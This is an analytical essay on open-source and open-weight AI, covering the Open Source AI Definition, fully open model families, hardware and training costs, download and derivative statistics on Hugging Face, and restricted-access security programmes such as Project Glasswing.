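### The Open Source AI Definition

A permissive licence does not by itself make a model open source. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which is built on four freedoms. People must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Open Source Initiative reasons that they can do this only if they have the materials a developer would work from when changing the system. For machine learning, these are:

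- Parameters: the weights and other settings, on terms the Initiative approves.
- Code: everything used to process the data, train the model and run it.
- Data information: a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five that passed, including OLMo and Pythia, and suggests that BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. Mixtral did not pass. Its developer, the French company Mistral, had used the Apache 2.0 licence but withheld the training data and code.

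The dispute is over whether a description of the data is enough. The Initiative's requirements depend on what the law allows the developer to do with each kind of data:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare: the developer must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect while it stays online: the developer must say where to find it.
- Obtainable data, including data for sale: the developer must say where to get it.
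- Unshareable data, such as patient records: the developer must describe it in detail.

In Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion*, critics argue that all training data should be public because outsiders otherwise cannot fully reproduce a model, and its transparency and security suffer. The Open Source Initiative replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because developers can often legally train on data that they may not share. Even the meaning of "public domain" varies by country. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, but if it describes them well, another hospital can assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own records. The Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that compulsory sharing would put open-source developers at a disadvantage to closed ones.

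This answer works well for people who want to modify a model, since someone who fine-tunes one seldom goes back to the original data, but it works less well for people who want to study one. The Initiative itself accepts that training data is important for studying models, and it includes study among its four freedoms. A description of the data would not tell the Peruvian group whether its test sentences were included. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) similarly argues that studying a model involves understanding its training data or procedures. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) valued the definition mainly for clarifying what is not open-source AI, and treated it as a starting point for settling the remaining questions.

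Some laws exempt open-source models from certain duties, so the label has legal consequences. Meanwhile, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

### What nobody can do with weights alone

Someone who has only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot repeat the original training or change a decision made early in it. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment at Tsinghua University, shows why that matters. The team tested whether the order of a model's training data still makes a difference after fine-tuning. They finished pretraining a partly trained model with 2 billion parameters in two ways. For the first version, they used the remaining data in random order. For the second, they put the better-rated material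 towards the end and averaged the weights of six late copies. The second version scored 57.8 on average across 15 tests, against 56.0 for the first.

Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions in the same way, and the second still performed better. They warn that some test questions may have been in the later data, which could explain part of the original lead, though probably not why it lasted after fine-tuning. Outsiders could not run this comparison if the developer had published only the finished weights.

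Tracing a fault to its cause also takes more than weights. Apertus is a fully open family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that their larger model got worse at mathematics during a final stage of training, so they left that stage out of the release. They later found that the decline was caused by two stages using different settings for splitting text into tokens. An outsider could look for such an error in published configurations but would have little chance of finding it in the weights.

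The same models have another fault, whose cause is still unknown. They sometimes claim that a different company made them, particularly in languages with little training data. The team checked its fine-tuning data and found nothing that would teach this. It now suspects text written by other AI models, either on the web or among the worked examples used in training. Access to the data let the team rule out the most obvious explanation, and because the data is public, anyone can keep looking for the cause.

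### Two fully open families

Apertus 1.5 comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its team published the weights, copies of the models saved at each stage of training, the code for preparing data, training and testing, and a list of every dataset with its version and licence. It also published the charter that describes how the models should behave. The team trained only on openly available data and left out websites whose owners had opted out of crawling, even where older crawls had already collected them. The models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, but people have to accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading them.

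Olmo comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. According to Ai2's paper *Olmo 3*, the version released in November 2025 includes the whole "model flow" and makes it possible to trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. Companies publish fully open models too. The chip maker AMD released Instella-MoE with checkpoints from every major stage, the data mixtures and the training code, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

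Xu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning and compared the larger Apertus model with others. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70 billion, fully open) | Olmo 3.1 (32 billion, fully open) | Gemma 4 (31 billion, open-weight) | Qwen3.5 (27 billion, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
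| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 52.9 | 65.3 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 | 83.0 |

The fully open models follow instructions nearly as well as the open-weight models but score well below them on most of the other tests, even though Apertus has more than twice as many parameters as either open-weight model. K2-V2, another fully open model with 70 billion parameters, came closer, scoring 73.3 on broad knowledge and 54.2 on advanced science. The two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, are also small. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen3.5, so the gap between fully open models and the best open-weight ones is probably larger than the gap in the table.

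Apertus does better in languages that large companies neglect. Xu and colleagues had bilingual people rate translations out of 100 without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in Switzerland, the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1 and its predecessor 51.8. The 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM scored 3.5, and Mistral's Ministral 3 scored zero. The raters came from the team and its professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain differences this large. The team had trained the new model specifically on Romansh varieties, which is close to what the Peruvian group wants to do for Quechua.

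### How much memory a model needs

Before it can run a model, a computer has to hold the weights in memory. Since a byte is eight bits, the sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly store weights at 16 bits each. Quantization compresses them to fewer bits, often four, usually with some loss of quality. Specialised groups quantize popular models for others to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes (GB) at four bits, or half a byte, each. Data-centre accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI, often have 80 GB of memory each, so at least 18 of them are needed to hold the weights alone.

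| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Least hardware at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One good consumer graphics card |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 640 GB | 160 GB | 2 accelerators of 80 GB, with no room to spare |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | 6 accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 accelerators |

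The 4-bit column is the realistic one for Kimi K3, since SemiAnalysis lists the model as using a 4-bit format. The true totals are somewhat higher because such formats also store scaling numbers. A running model also needs working memory to keep intermediate results for every token it has read. This memory grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users, and Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens.

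Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always in use. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, since the next token may need different experts.

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. The weights of the larger Apertus model take up 132 GB, which fits on two accelerators. Training it also requires storing extra numbers for each weight, which brings the total to about 1,200 GB, or 15 accelerators. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, avoids most of this extra memory.

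### What running, fine-tuning and pretraining cost

Running a model through somebody else's API is the cheapest way to start. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for the full GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. If each of the Peruvian group's 2,000 test questions took 500 tokens to ask and 500 to answer, the test would cost $5.80. Renting an eight-accelerator server to run its own copy would cost the group $576 a day, however few questions came in, assuming a price of $3 per accelerator per hour. A group with modest traffic therefore needs a reason other than cost, such as privacy, to run a large model itself.

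Fine-tuning can be cheap as well. One of the last training stages of the smaller Apertus model took two hours on 128 accelerators. The table below uses the same assumed price to estimate the cost of that stage and of larger jobs that Xu and colleagues describe. In the table, continued pretraining is the further pretraining that turned the first generation of Apertus into the second.

| Work | Accelerator-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
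|---|---|---|
| One short fine-tuning stage, 8 billion parameters | 256 | $768 |
| Continued pretraining, 8 billion parameters | 225,000 | $675,000 |
| Continued pretraining, 70 billion parameters | 1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| The project's whole allocation | 9 million | $27 million |

That fine-tuning stage was deliberately light, and teaching a model a new language would take more. Continued pretraining of the same model still took almost 900 times as much computing. Pretraining Apertus from scratch used between four and five times as much energy as the continued pretraining, and leading models cost far more to train than Apertus. The price of a final training run is also a poor guide to the price of a project, as the last row shows, because the project has to pay for preparation, trial runs and tests as well.

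### Skills

Seger and colleagues judged that a graduate course may be enough for someone to start fine-tuning. But it is easy to damage a model without noticing. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the smaller Apertus model, mostly on short conversations, its score for finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 61.5 to 18.9. A further stage with long examples brought it back to 59.5. A group that tested only short questions would have released the damaged version. Tests can also underrate models that reason step by step, because standard settings often cut long answers short and then mark them wrong.

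Fine-tuning also requires suitable data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that many people who could download an open model may not have this data or the means to collect and clean it.

Pretraining requires specialists whom small groups rarely employ. Apertus 1.5 had a core team of 23 and more than 80 other contributors. At one point training slowed to about a tenth of its normal speed, but only after a restart and only on 256 or more linked machines. The supercomputing centre's engineers traced the problem to a memory limit in the network software. Internet providers also blacklisted an address that the team shared with unrelated scientific projects, because the team was downloading images in bulk. Published code can help later teams avoid these problems, but they will still need people who can diagnose new ones.

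### Who owns the computing and the data

David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Open (for Business)* (2023) that open models leave power with the companies that already have it. A programmer with a laptop can rebuild and improve ordinary software, so publishing the source code provides most of what outsiders need. AI depends on costly resources "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). The paper accepts that the most open AI systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and extend them. But building a large model from scratch, or serving one to millions of people, still takes computing, data and labour that few organisations can afford. Companies may even strengthen their position by publishing a model, since outsiders improve it for free and get used to its maker's tools.

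One reply is that outsiders can rent computing hardware. Renting enough for the fine-tuning stage in the table would cost less than a laptop. This answers the complaint about cost, but the companies that own the data centres would still hold power over outsiders, because they collect the rent and can raise prices or turn customers away.

A group can download a model small enough for its own desktop computer, then run and adapt it without paying anyone. Researchers with little computing power can now also study how models learn. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five fully open models in November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, intended for modest hardware. But most groups that adapt a small model still rely on a better-funded developer to train it, and that developer may keep the next version closed.

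Pretraining is getting cheaper too. Luo and colleagues trained their best 2-billion-parameter model for less than $6,900, in under 18 days, on at most 96 consumer graphics cards. They estimate that reproducing SmolLM3-3B, a somewhat larger fully open model, would cost $719,000, and that Meta's Llama-3.2-3B cost over $1.5 million. They describe existing open recipes as "open to the world but out of reach" for poorer laboratories. The $6,900 figure covers only active training hours at rental prices, and an investment firm provided computing for the project. Their model also only approached the performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, so the result does not bring outsiders closer to the frontier.

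Public computing comes closest to answering the argument about ownership. Xu and colleagues trained Apertus on Alps, a supercomputer at CSCS, using up to 512 linked machines with four accelerators each. BLOOM's developers used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The European Union's EuroHPC programme gives researchers and companies time on publicly owned machines. Users still have to win an allocation and share the machines. For about two weeks, another project needed all of Alps, and Apertus trained only on nights and weekends. Public programmes also buy their accelerators from the same few suppliers as everyone else, and the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource relies partly on company donations. But a public body can decide to train a model for a language that no company finds profitable and publish everything about it, as the Swiss institutions did for Romansh. Widder,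 West and Whittaker are right that releasing weights does not create that capacity, and a government that wants it has to pay for machines and staff.

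## Has releasing weights widened participation?

In 2023 Seger and colleagues predicted that open release would help outsiders most in adapting models to new uses, somewhat in safety research, and least in advancing the frontier. They also warned that it could strengthen the original developer, because outsiders would improve its technology for free. Later records provide evidence on all of these predictions, but more on some than others. Many more people adapt and redistribute models than in 2022, but most start from base models made by a small group of companies. The leading company in that group has changed several times.

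Most of the records come from Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to publish and download model files. In 2025 the site grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models, according to Hugging Face (2026).

### Whose models people download

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. It uses internal logs from Hugging Face, where some of the researchers work.

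Raw download counts are misleading because software downloads models too. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, have it fetch a small old model called OPT-125M during routine tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues applied three filters to remove such noise:

- They counted at most one download per user, per model, per day.
- They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4% of downloads.
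- For their main results, they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time.

The age limit has the largest effect. Longpre and colleagues repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Without a limit, models from before 2023 held a large share for years, mostly because old software kept downloading them. With a six-month limit, the trends were the same but sharper.

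Annotators also examined 2,875 models by hand to record details such as whether the training data was public. These were the 200 most downloaded models of each week, and they accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

Until late 2022, most of the popular models classified or searched text. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and within about a year image generators of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20%. Thousands of people trained and shared small add-ons for it, many of them LoRA adapters that imitated a particular artistic style. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half.

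The table shows what kinds of developer gained, as a percentage of downloads in the hand-checked sample.

| Developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Individual users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Non-profits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Individuals and volunteer groups gained almost all of the share that companies lost. Universities and non-profits, which supporters of open release often name as its main beneficiaries, had about the same share at the end as at the start.

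From late 2024 a few developers again began to gain a larger share of downloads, this time in China. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, together accounted for 14%.

People also knew less about what they were downloading. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, while models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Part of the change came from a shift in demand towards generative models, whose developers tend not to disclose their data.

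The average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority with powerful hardware pulled up the average, but most downloads were still of models that fit on an ordinary computer.

### Two ways to measure concentration

Longpre and colleagues used two standard measures from economics to follow these shifts. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares. If three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, it is:

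0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

The index is 1 when one developer has everything and close to 0 when many developers have small shares. Squaring the shares gives the biggest ones most of the weight. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of developers of equal size that would produce the same value, which here is about 2.6.

In 2021 the index stood at about 0.3 for developers and 0.6 for countries, equivalent to three or four equal developers and fewer than two equal countries. (The paper lists the two values in the opposite order, but the United States alone had over 60% of downloads, which already contributes more than 0.36 to the index for countries.)

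The Gini coefficient uses every developer's share, not just the leaders' shares. It is the average difference between two developers' shares, divided by twice the average share. It runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to nearly 1, when one developer has almost everything. For the three developers above, it is 0.20.

If 97 hobbyists then each publish a model that nobody downloads, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 0.38, because their squared shares are zero, but the Gini coefficient jumps to 0.98. A high Gini coefficient can therefore mean that many newcomers have started publishing, which most people would call wider participation. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the better guide to whether a few developers dominate, but neither measure shows how many people take part.

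Downloads became less concentrated among models, developers and countries until 2024, then started to become more concentrated again in 2025. They were probably never as concentrated as one popular statistic suggests. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives nearly the same figure. This looks like a misreading, because Longpre and colleagues found exactly the same share for their 2,875 hand-checked models, which were the top 200 of each week, not of the whole period. The corrected figure still shows high concentration, since 2,875 models are only about 0.15% of those on the site.

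### Who gets the credit for an altered model

The most downloaded developer of recent models was the community account of LM Studio, an application for running models on one's own computer. It had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek or Alibaba. Two similar accounts together had another 8%: comfy, which serves users of an image-generation tool, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple's chips.

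Some groups publish quantized or converted versions of other developers' models instead of training base models themselves. This work has become more important as models have grown. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Longpre and colleagues compare these groups to cloud providers, because they turn a model that few people could run into one that many can. The groups also influence which models ordinary users try, since most users cannot run a model that nobody has compressed.

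Whether this counts as a spread of power depends on who gets the credit. Suppose people download 100 models:

- 30 copies of Qwen from Alibaba's own page
- 20 copies of Llama from Meta's page
- 30 copies of Qwen that a repackager has compressed
- 20 copies of Qwen that a hobbyist has fine-tuned

If each of 100 downloads counts for whoever uploaded the file, four developers have 30%, 20%, 30% and 20%, and the field looks competitive, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.26. If each counts for whoever trained the base model, Alibaba has 80%, Meta has 20%, and the index rises to 0.68, which looks close to a monopoly.

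Longpre and colleagues used both methods. Their ranking of developers appears to credit uploaders, since LM Studio comes first. For their charts over time, they traced each model through its listed parents to the original model and credited its developer. If a model listed several parents, they followed the first, and if it listed none, they credited the uploader.

The rise of developers outside the top 20 to over half of downloads comes from the second method, which traced downloads incompletely. It mapped family relations only for the hand-checked sample, and LM Studio's account still appears among the leading developers in the traced chart, although LM Studio trains no base models and should have almost no downloads credited to it. Some of the downloads credited to small developers therefore belong to larger ones, but the number is unknown.

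Other counts show a much larger Chinese lead. The study's public dashboard, as reported in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, gave China 44.2% of downloads of new models, the United States 27.9% and individual users 13.9%, compared with 33.8% for individual users in the paper. Crediting downloads to the developers of base models would shift them from individuals to companies, which could explain the difference, though the dashboard's less precise data may also contribute.

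*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 main language models from established developers and deliberately leaves out small developers. It finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. The figures are useful for comparing the companies that train base models, but they cannot show whether individuals have gained or lost.

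### What download counts leave out

Someone who downloads a model may build a product on it, run it once, or never open it. A company may download a model once and serve millions of customers from that copy. Lambert and Brand point out that automated tests inflate download counts, especially for small models, and that people also download models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

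Download totals also depend heavily on the rules for counting. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's open-weight models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while Lambert and Brand counted 942 million for Qwen over more than two years, up to March 2026. Qwen was growing fast, but even at its February rate of 154 million a month, it would have gained less than a billion in six months. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in which files were counted and how.

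Download counts are also a poor measure of a model's worth to a small community. If the Peruvian group published its Quechua model and 60 clinics and schools downloaded it, the project would be a success, but Longpre and colleagues would have excluded it for having fewer than 200 downloads. About half of the models on Hugging Face fall below that threshold. Many of them are surely abandoned experiments, but Hugging Face observes that specialised communities often keep reusing each other's work even when downloads are modest.

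Seger and colleagues warned that open-source communities were fairly homogeneous in wealth, culture, gender and location, so giving power to them was not the same as giving it to everyone. The data also do not show where most of the participants are. Longpre and colleagues did not record individual users' countries, to protect privacy, and international groups have no single country. Individual users and international groups together accounted for 57.6% of recent downloads. If the Peruvians had published under a personal account, their work would not have been counted under Peru. Among developers with a known country, no African or Latin American country made the top ten.

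Open models are only part of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, which found that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Building on a hosted model leaves no record on Hugging Face, so the site's records cannot show how many people who adapted an open model would otherwise have used a hosted one, and how many would have built nothing.

### Adapting models to new uses

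Derivative models are better evidence than downloads that people are building on released models, because somebody had to make each one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One model from IBM had 146 descendants, many of them made by open-source developers. Some families spanned several generations, as people adapted models that others had already adapted.

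By August 2026, Hugging Face hosted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, according to a company report quoted by Constellation Research. People added about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. Since the rate was fairly steady, interest did not depend only on new releases.

These totals also depend on what is counted. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen label. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a group that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, so some of the apparent builders are repackagers. Lambert and Brand used a stricter definition, which left out models that someone had only converted to run on home computers and required more than five downloads.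 Their figures still show an active field in which people quickly adopted new base models.

Outsiders have contributed data as well as models. The number of robotics datasets on Hugging Face rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the site's largest category of data. The datasets cover subjects from household tasks to driving. Robotics researchers cannot simply collect such material from the web, as developers of language models did with text, but a large and scattered community can gather it well.

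Seger and colleagues correctly expected most activity to be in adaptation. The evidence is weaker on how many people are involved, because one enthusiast can publish dozens of derivatives, and weaker still on how useful those derivatives are. Hugging Face cites research that found engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so a hospital or ministry that wants to rely on a volunteer's derivative has to consider whether anyone will still be maintaining it next year.

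### Open models in scientific research

Scientific papers can be used to study participation without relying on download counts. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles published up to June 2026 for the names of language models.

A model's name in an article does not show that the researchers used the model. "Solar" usually refers to solar energy and only occasionally to the language model SOLAR, and researchers often mention models they have not used. Dunivin therefore trained one text classifier to decide whether an ambiguous name referred to a language model, and another to decide whether the researchers had used the model themselves. A third removed researchers' acknowledgements of a chatbot's help with writing or similar tasks. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 onwards. The classifier for use agreed with labels from another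 language model about 89% of the time, so the totals are approximate.

Dunivin then separated papers that used one family of models from those that used several. Researchers who used one family had usually picked it as a tool for a job, while those who used several were usually comparing models and wanted a broad selection. The table gives the percentage of papers in each group that used a given family in the first half of 2026.

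| Family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2 | 32.9 |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| Qwen (mostly open-weight) | 22.0 | 62.1 |
| Llama (open-weight) | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek (open-weight) | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral (open-weight) | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0 | 87.2 |

Researchers have quickly moved away from OpenAI's GPT models, which appeared in 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in single-family papers, while Llama fell from a peak of 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%, so researchers have not moved towards open models in general.

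To study geography, Dunivin used the 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author's institution was known. In this group, open-weight use rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure is lower than the 44.0% in the table, probably because papers that used open-weight models were more likely to lack this country information.

Papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model compared with papers with no link to China, after adjustment for research field and date. If 20% of papers with no link to China used one, about 36% of comparable papers from Chinese institutions would. The preference was for Chinese models rather than for open-weight models in general. In 2026, the adjusted chance of choosing a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no link to China.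 The adjusted chance of choosing another open-weight model was slightly lower for papers from Chinese institutions, at 15.0% compared with 18.5%.

Dunivin concludes that scientists choose models for their price, performance, language and availability rather than out of a commitment to open science, and that many of the models that suit them happen to be open. This is convincing, but it does little to weaken the case for open release. The Peruvian group would also choose a model because it was cheap and good at languages, and would benefit from the weights whether or not it cared about openness. Chinese open-weight models have also spread beyond China. Among papers with no Chinese link, the chance of choosing one had been 0.3% in 2023. American companies have adopted them too, which has alarmed two congressional committee chairs.

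A bigger limitation of the study as evidence about participation is that Dunivin counted any use of a model in research, from training it to sending it a list of questions. Many people use Qwen or DeepSeek through an API, without downloading the weights. A psychologist who classified 10,000 survey answers with a hosted copy of Qwen would therefore appear in the figures, even though that work, while perhaps valuable, is using AI rather than developing it.

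### Safety research and the frontier

The second prediction is hard to test because none of these counts separates safety research from other work. The closest evidence is Dunivin's group of papers that used several model families, since many of them evaluate models. Of the papers in this group, 87.2% included at least one model with open weights, which is consistent with open release helping evaluators. But evaluators can often use a hosted model instead, and a paper's list of models does not show whether anyone altered a model or studied its internals, which is where weights matter most.

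The third prediction, that outsiders would do least at the frontier, has held up for individuals and small groups. Lambert and Brand attributed the main open language models to only 24 organisations, nearly all of them companies. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 *Science* study by Nur Ahmed and others that traced 96% of recent advances in AI to industry. Individual users ranked fourth among the creators of new models that trended on Hugging Face in 2025, but people can create a popular model by adapting somebody else's.

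More companies now release open models, though, and the best ones no longer come from the companies that led in 2023. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 models or other projects in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as much as the year before. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 put China ahead of the United States in a public ranking of open models, in which people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them.

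Open release may have helped these newcomers, who could study and build on published models. But they also had large budgets, their own engineers and access to computing, and Seger and colleagues had named the lack of these as the real obstacle. The download records cannot show how much each factor contributed. Tencent's entry gives a university or volunteer group another developer's base models to choose from, but no part in making them.

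### Does release entrench the original developer?

Seger and colleagues argued that outsiders gain influence at first, but the company releasing the weights gains more over time. Outsiders' adaptations fit its architecture, so it can put the best ones into its own products at little cost, and it can easily hire people who learned on its tools.

Figures on derivatives give some support to the concern that releasing weights leaves important decisions with the original developers. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Alibaba's engineers now make choices that affect most new open language projects. If their vocabulary splits Quechua words into too many tokens, for example, thousands of derivatives will do the same. The Open Source Initiative makes a similar point about withheld data and code. When outsiders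 cannot see how a developer made a model, they adopt the developer's decisions by default.

Companies also have commercial reasons to release models. Dunivin lists several, including attracting developers, setting standards and weakening rivals that sell access through APIs. In *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2025) studied what companies gained from "democratising AI" by examining 43 cases in which they donated AI software to the Linux Foundation. But a commercial motive does not prove that the strategy works.

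The strongest evidence against entrenchment is how quickly leaders have fallen. Mistral was largely responsible for Europe's early success. European models were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024, but only 4% in February 2026. Meta led next, peaking at 44% in August 2024 before falling to 11%. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Meta had 37.4% of open-model traffic in January 2025. A year later, none of its models were among the ten most used open models. Both companies lost their lead despite having all the advantages that are supposed to entrench a leader, including a large community that knew their tools.

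Outsiders could switch models because little tied them to any one developer. Someone starting a project can choose any base model, and the newest is often the best. Hugging Face observes that organisations which stop updating their models lose users quickly. So a developer that opens its weights has to keep updating its models to keep its users, at least for now. Qwen has led for longer than its predecessors, with 40% or more of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026, and may be harder to displace.

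The figures cover only new derivatives, however, and people with finished products can switch models less easily. The Peruvian group could not switch from Llama to Qwen without training a new adapter, testing it and persuading the clinics to accept it. A company could therefore still have influence over many existing projects after losing most new ones.

There is much less evidence on whether outside improvements get back to the original developer. When volunteers publish a better way to fine-tune Qwen, Alibaba can use it, but so can DeepSeek and Meta. Alibaba's advantage is greatest with improvements that consist of weights. It can add a LoRA adapter for Qwen directly to its own model, whereas a competitor with a different architecture can reuse only the method or the training examples. A licence that forbids using a model to improve rival models, as Llama 2's did, can increase the original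 developer's advantage.

Testing this part of the argument would require knowing which outside improvements a developer had adopted, what they were worth to it, and how many people it had hired from the community around its models. Download and derivative counts don't measure any of this. Meta's decline suggests that the benefits to a developer are limited, since whatever Meta got back from the Llama community was not enough to keep that community. Alibaba may do better, but only its staff can know how much of Qwen's progress has come from outside.

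## Participation through restricted access and joint projects

A developer can involve outsiders in AI development without publishing a model's weights. How much they participate depends on whom the developer admits, what they can change, whether they have a say in the model's design, and how long their access lasts. The largest recent trials of vetted access have been in computer security, because a model that finds software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them.

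### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too risky to offer to the public. The partners in Project Glasswing, as the scheme was called, used the model to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic reported that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

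In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, named NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the organisations with access.

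This is a sensible way to choose 200 organisations, but it leaves nearly everyone out. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such capabilities, and its partners were at most one in a thousand of them.

Admitting more people to look for flaws would not by itself make software safer, because somebody has to fix the flaws they find. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that maintainers had fixed only 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them through the project, about 6%. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs and may not have time to handle many reports at once. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help these volunteers.

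Glasswing partners could prompt the model, build tools around it and repair their own code, but they could not alter the model. Anthropic said conversations with the software industry and governments had influenced how it expanded the programme. That gave outsiders some say over who got access, but not over the model's design.

### Fable and Mythos

Later in June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked or limited risky work in fields such as cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers.

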